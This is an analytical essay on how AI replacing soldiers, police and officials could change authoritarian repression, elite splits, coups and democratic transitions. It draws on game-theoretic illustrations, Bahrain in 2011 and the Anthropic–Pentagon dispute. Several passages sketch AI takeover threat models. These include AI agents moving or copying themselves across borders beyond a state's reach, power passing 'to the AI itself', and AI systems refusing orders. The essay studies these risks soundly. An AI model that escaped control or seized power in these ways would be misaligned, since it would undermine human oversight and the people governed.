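Amnesties and reserved seats rewarded rulers for leaving. Before that, in most transitions, softliners relied on voters, strikers, churches and crowds for help against colleagues who opposed any opening. Repression also depended on people who were willing to fire on the crowd. Several researchers now ask what would change if AI systems could do the work of soldiers, police and officials. No government is known to have such a force yet, so they mostly infer their answers from how earlier dictatorships worked.

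### Six kinds of help

AI would replace some kinds of popular support much more easily than others. The entries in the right-hand column below are inferences, based on the assumption of AI that can do most office work and most of the physical work of policing.

| What outside support supplied | Example | What AI could replace |
|---|---|---|
| Proof that the regime was unpopular | Chile's independent vote count in 1988 | Private estimates of opinion, but not a public result |
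| A signal on which wavering insiders could coordinate | Poland's 1989 election, after which two allied parties left the communists | The soldiers and officials who would have acted on the signal |
| A higher risk that repression would fail | South Korea's crowds in 1987, which overwhelmed the riot police | The police and soldiers whose exhaustion or doubts raised the risk |
| Economic disruption | Poland's strikes in 1988 | Strikers in any job that AI can do |
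| Votes and legitimacy | Spain's referendum in 1976 | Some of the voluntary cooperation that legitimacy brings, but not the votes |
| Protection against hardliners | Brazil's outcry over Herzog's death, which helped Geisel dismiss a commander | A loyal guard for whichever faction commands the systems |

A dictator might use AI to estimate public opinion from what people write, buy and watch, but frightened people hide their grievances and feign loyalty. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) uses the economist Timur Kuran's term for this, preference falsification, and warns that rulers can mistake the compliance for support. Even accurate estimates would mostly help hardliners, because a ruler who knows he would lose a vote can avoid calling one. A private estimate would also have been little use to a dissenting commander like Matthei in Chile, who needed a result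 that his colleagues had seen too.

Soldiers look for such signals as much as ministers do. In the interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, describes the political scientist Naunihal Singh's view that soldiers in a crisis mostly want to end up on the winning side. Automated units would have no careers to protect, so a huge crowd or a lost election would not necessarily change what they do, though either could still affect the people who command them.

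Strikes would lose much of their force if employers could replace the strikers. But employers could replace clerks with software well before they could replace miners with machines, and workers who keep power stations and data centers running might gain leverage.

A popular mandate, such as the one Suárez won in his referendum, is harder to replace because AI could not supply one. AI could, however, make such a mandate matter less if the state no longer needed citizens' cooperation.

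A softliner would need the public less for protection against hardliners if he had AI guards that obeyed him without question. If his rivals controlled those guards, a crowd would not be enough to protect him.

### When repression almost never fails

The earlier illustration of Przeworski's liberalization game can show what automated forces would change. Once society has organized, the liberalizers compare reform, worth 1, with repression, worth 2(1 − *r*), where *r* is the risk that repression fails.

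| *r* | Value of repression | Value of reform | What liberalizers do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.6 | 1 | Reform |
| 0.3 | 1.4 | 1 | Repress |
| 0.05 | 1.9 | 1 | Repress |
| 0 | 2 | 1 | Repress |

If *r* is close to zero and everyone knows it, society enters the official institutions instead of organizing, so liberalizers can open the regime safely. In the game, rulers therefore open readily, and none of these openings leads to democracy.

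Mistakes about *r* produced transitions in the original game, but with automated forces they would no longer bring democracy either. Larger crowds might hardly change *r*, and repression would succeed if society organized by mistake.

A liberalizer who privately values democracy at 3.5 would still choose reform over repression. But with *r* near zero, society would organize only if it believed he would not repress it, so he would have to reveal his preferences. Hardliners could then try to remove him before the opening went any further.

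Popular ruling parties might still hold competitive elections. In the South Korea illustration, agreeing to a direct election was better for the ruling party than a crackdown if its chance of winning plus *r* exceeded two-thirds. Even with *r* at zero, a party that put its chance of winning at 80 percent would agree to the election. But if it lost, it could cancel the result at almost no risk, so even an honest count would not make the country democratic.

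One can also infer that AI might stop rulers from opening the regime at all, which would worsen the outlook for democracy. In the game, a broadened dictatorship is worth 4 to them because they gain from having more supporters. If AI did the work they wanted those supporters for, that value might fall below the 3 they get from staying closed.

Automation could also make it harder for rulers to leave power. In the amnesty illustration, the army deterred prosecution as long as its chance of a successful coup was above 25 percent. Rulers who handed automated forces to an elected government might no longer be able to threaten a coup, and would then have more reason to stay in power.

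These results all use invented payoffs and assume that the forces obey whoever is in charge. An *r* of zero is a limiting case, but in the illustration any value below one-half leads liberalizers to repress, so automation would not have to be perfect to change the outcome.

### The check that soldiers and officials provide

In 2016 the researcher Heather Roff made an early version of this argument on the political science blog Duck of Minerva. Leaders survive by rewarding the people who keep them in power, and she argued that automated force could free an authoritarian leader from this need. A reader added that even partial automation would help such a leader, because he would need a smaller loyal force.

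Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, extends the argument to the rest of the state. It points out that even dictators rely on soldiers, civil servants and a broad workforce, which spreads power through society. If AI surpassed human experts, a ruler could replace these people with systems loyal to him alone. He could eventually replace the insiders who had backed him too, so they would lose their leverage along with everyone else.

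In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) expect the same check to weaken even if nobody sets out to seize power. They argue that security forces restrain a government because it cannot do too much harm to the groups its soldiers come from, and because soldiers and police can refuse particular orders. Governments also need people to pay taxes and obey most laws voluntarily. The paper compares a state that lives on AI profits to a rentier state, which can live on oil revenue and so has less need to listen to taxpayers.

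The transitions support the premise that soldiers' obedience has limits. Portuguese soldiers refused to fire on Captain Maia's column in 1974, and some of Chun's generals advised him against martial law in 1987. But soldiers' ability to disobey has also helped hardliners. Tejero defied Spain's elected government by storming parliament, and fear of mutiny limited what Alfonsín could do in Argentina. A reforming leader with fully obedient forces would have had less to fear from hardline officers. Automating the forces would remove a check on softliners as well as hardliners, so its effect on an opening would depend heavily on who held command at the time.

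In *Tearing at the Seams?*, von Knebel (2026) doubts that fear of revolt was the main reason elites extended the vote, noting that democracy correlates only weakly with how heavily armed citizens are. He argues that rulers gave people political rights largely because they needed willing soldiers and educated workers, and that automation could end both needs.

Gun ownership is a poor measure of *r*, however, since South Korea's protesters overwhelmed the police even though few South Koreans owned guns. Von Knebel's explanation also fits Europe's older democratizations better than the transitions after 1974, few of which followed a ruler's need to raise a mass army. If he is right, though, automation would weaken the case for democracy even in countries where nobody expects an uprising.

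### What is automated in late 2026

AI currently helps security forces watch people much more than it replaces those forces. Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026), in *From Democracies to Autocracies*, studied six systems in the United States, Britain, the Netherlands, Israel, China and Russia. They chose systems for surveillance, predictive policing or information control, including American license-plate readers and British vans with facial recognition. Such systems can identify people for officers to stop or investigate, but a government still needs people to make arrests and face crowds.

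China's government has some of the world's most advanced surveillance, yet it also relies on neighborhood committees, local officials and community police stations. Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues (2026) report in *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence* that recorded incidents of dissent there have kept rising. This trend shows that surveillance has not stopped people from gathering, but it is not a sign that the regime is about to open, because many Chinese protests are about unpaid wages, seized land or pollution.

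Anastasopoulos and Lian write that street cameras could not keep millions of Iranians at home in January 2026, and that the regime survived by using live fire and foreign militias. People did the killing, so *r* still depends mainly on whether armed people obey.

Carrozza and colleagues think AI may matter most in countries that are becoming more authoritarian. A government that could never have built China's network of informants and officials can now buy ready-made parts of a surveillance system. This would threaten the pluralism by default that Levitsky and Way found in weak states. Better surveillance would not have given Kyrgyzstan's president enough loyal police in 2010, but it might help a similar ruler use the few he has.

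### Can rulers trust the machines?

Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that AI leaves dictators with a calibration dilemma. Any system that predicts who is dangerous needs a threshold for flagging people. A low threshold catches more real opponents but also flags many harmless citizens, who may turn against the regime. Raising it spares more of those citizens but misses real opponents.

The problem is severe because active dissidents are rare. If a population of one million includes ten real threats, a system that correctly classifies 99 percent of threats and 99 percent of innocent people would probably flag all ten threats, along with about 10,000 innocent people. Only about one in a thousand of the people flagged would be a threat.

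A system with a lower error rate could change this arithmetic, although Anastasopoulos and Lian say that no amount of computing power can. If it wrongly flagged only one innocent person in 10,000, it would raise about 100 false alarms alongside the ten real threats, few enough for a police force to check by hand. The other problems they raise are harder to fix with better technology. Citizens change their behavior once they learn what the system looks for, and local officials distort the data to please their superiors.

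The calibration dilemma, however, is about finding dissidents, not about whether forces obey. A regime that cannot predict who will organize a protest can still break one up if its forces follow orders. Poor prediction might leave a dictatorship with frequent protests and an *r* close to zero. A softliner would then have trouble turning popular anger into pressure on his colleagues.

Other writers expect AI to make authoritarian states less secure. Veitch (2025), in *Algorithmic A-Legality*, argues that such states control people through threats and appeals to loyalty, neither of which works on software. They cannot jail an AI agent, and it can move or copy itself across borders. If automation also made many workers redundant, rulers who justify their power by economic growth would have less to offer them. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, in an interview that SpotMedia published as *AI is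 not all good news for dictators*, says that an AI system could take over a dictatorship more easily than a democracy, where many independent institutions could oppose it.

These are good reasons for a dictator to hesitate, and if he keeps human soldiers in charge of important weapons, they can still refuse orders. But a ruler's insecurity does not by itself help citizens. If his systems failed or turned against him, power might pass to another faction, to the engineers who could restore control, or to the AI itself, and none of them would necessarily need votes.

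### Bahrain in 2011

Some rulers have already tried to avoid depending on their citizens by recruiting security forces abroad. The forum post *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman* compares autonomous weapons to the old practice of hiring police from a different ethnic group from the people they control. Bahrain, a small Gulf monarchy with a Sunni ruling family and a Shia majority, is a modern example.

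In February 2011 a very large share of Bahrain's citizens joined protests for political reform. The ruling family was divided. MERIP's *No Dialogue in Bahrain* (2014) reports that Crown Prince Salman, who presented himself as a reformer, negotiated secretly with al-Wifaq, the main Shia opposition group. The hardliners were the prime minister and the Khawalid, a branch of the family whose members held several senior posts, including command of the military. In Good Authority's *Elite Fragmentation and Securitization in Bahrain*, Toby Matthiesen explains that a settlement might have strengthened the crown prince but that the hardliners could have lost their positions.

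Conditions for a bargain therefore looked promising, with a softliner at the top of the regime, an organized opposition to negotiate with, and enormous crowds. But in mid-March the government declared a state of emergency, troops arrived from Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, and the security forces crushed the protests within days.

Bahrain's security forces consisted largely of foreigners and naturalized citizens, and Matthiesen judges that they were unlikely to defect or resist orders. Al-Shehabi made the same point during the crackdown in *Demography and Bahrain's Unrest* (2011), adding that strikes by Bahrainis did less damage because Bahrainis made up less than a quarter of the labor force. In *Sectarianism and Coup-Proofing Strategies in Bahrain*, Laurence Louër writes that the forces defended the regime "without any qualms" and attributes this partly to the exclusion of Shias.

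King Hamad and the crown prince had courted Shias during the previous decade, but Matthiesen found that after the crackdown Shias became less and less important as potential supporters in the family's power struggles. The hardliners had gained influence by force and did not need Shia votes or labor to keep it. After the uprising, the rulers had trouble finding loyal recruits at home and looked abroad for more, according to the Middle East Institute, NUS's *The Baloch Network behind Bahrain’s Regime Stability*.

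Bahrain's earlier history also resembles the game with a low *r*. After an uprising in the 1990s, the new ruler, Hamad, released political prisoners and allowed limited reforms. The monarchy broadened its base of support for a time but kept control of who governed.

The analogy with AI is imperfect, however:

- Foreign soldiers have to be paid, and they can quit or take a better offer.
- Bahrain's rulers relied on neighboring armies and on Western governments that imposed no serious penalties, so the composition of their own forces cannot explain the whole outcome.
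- The regime had popular allies too, since many Sunni citizens supported or accepted the crackdown.

An automated force might be easier to expand than a foreign one, but it would depend on whoever maintained it. Bahrain's experience makes it plausible that a split regime can ignore huge crowds when its forces have few ties to the protesters, but it cannot show whether machines would be as reliable as those forces.

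### One commander, rivals, or systems that refuse

How automation affects elite splits depends on who can give orders to the automated systems. The consequences below are inferences, because no country has yet automated enough of its security forces to test them.

If one ruler commanded everything, colleagues who disagreed with him could do little about it. In Przeworski's tipping diagram, no number of defecting insiders might be enough to force an opening, whatever outside allies they had. The regime would open only if the ruler wanted it to. His death could still start a struggle, because someone would have to take command, and a dictator who had made the AI systems loyal to him personally might leave no clear successor.

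If rival factions each controlled some of the AI systems, splits would matter again. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, recommends spreading data centers, chip supply and access to advanced AI among many parties to prevent an extreme concentration of power. That would make it harder for anyone to rule alone, but the rivals would not necessarily turn to citizens for help. They might care more about the people who control chips, electricity and engineering skill.

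Suppose, hypothetically, that power is worth 10 to a faction with even odds of winning it, so fighting alone is worth 5. An alliance with engineers and suppliers raises the odds to 70 percent, but the favors owed to them reduce the prize to 9, so the alliance is worth 6.3. An alliance with citizens requires free elections, which reduce the prize to 7. The faction would do better with citizens only if they raised its odds above 90 percent. Crowds might do that if they could persuade the other side's soldiers to desert, but they probably couldn't if the other side used machines instead.

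Elections also appeal to rivals because they can settle a contest without a war. Losers accept the result partly because a side with many voters could also raise many fighters. If armies no longer needed many people, an election would be a much weaker guide to who would win a fight, and the loser would have less reason to accept defeat.

Readers of *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman* disagreed about how much rulers with advanced AI would still need citizens. One thought that a state built on it would need only a few technology executives and some thousands of exceptional engineers. Another replied that a hostile population can deny a government access to a territory's resources, so robots could not secure a mine without local consent unless the ruler was willing to kill or expel the inhabitants. If the second reader is right, rivals would still compete for public support wherever they needed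 people's land or labor and were unwilling to use that much violence.

Third, the systems, or the companies that supply them, might refuse unlawful orders. Forethought recommends that AI systems follow the law, that militaries buy them from several providers, and that no one person direct enough of them to stage a coup. These measures would restore some of the discretion soldiers have now. Forethought's recommendations are mainly for democracies, though, and in a dictatorship the law may permit the repression.

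AI systems that followed Chile's constitution would have refused to help Pinochet overturn the plebiscite. But in Taiwan, Lee Teng-hui had legal authority to repress the students in 1990, so the same rule would not have protected them. The South Korean commanders who opposed using troops in 1987 were also worried about repeating Gwangju, a separate concern from whether martial law was legal. A system that refused only unlawful orders would not refuse for that reason.

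### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

A legal fight in the United States has tested whether an AI supplier can refuse certain military uses of its models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, would not let the military use them for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance, and in March 2026 the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk. According to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic argued that AI was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that domestic surveillance violated fundamental rights. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth argued that the company's restrictions could endanger military operations.

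The courts have so far disagreed with each other. In August a federal judge in San Francisco struck down a parallel designation, ruling that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views. She also blocked an order that barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. On September 25 an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority took seriously the danger of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during important operations.

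On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposed American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. On November 20, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree.

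The dispute shows that control over military AI is divided for now, since a private company could set conditions that the government did not want. But refusal can be costly. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business. Buying from several companies, as Forethought recommends, prevents a government from depending on any one of them, but also makes it easier to replace a company that refuses with one that accepts the government's terms. Refusal would limit a government only if the other capable suppliers refused too, or if the government could not build its own systems.

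Anthropic could also take the government to court and win at least one ruling. A company in a dictatorship probably could not, unless the rulers were divided and one faction had reason to protect it. As the majority's concern about models shutting down suggests, a military wants systems that never fail to carry out an order, but a system that can refuse an unlawful order might also refuse a lawful one by mistake. Commanders therefore have a reason to remove the safeguard even if they do not plan to misuse the systems.
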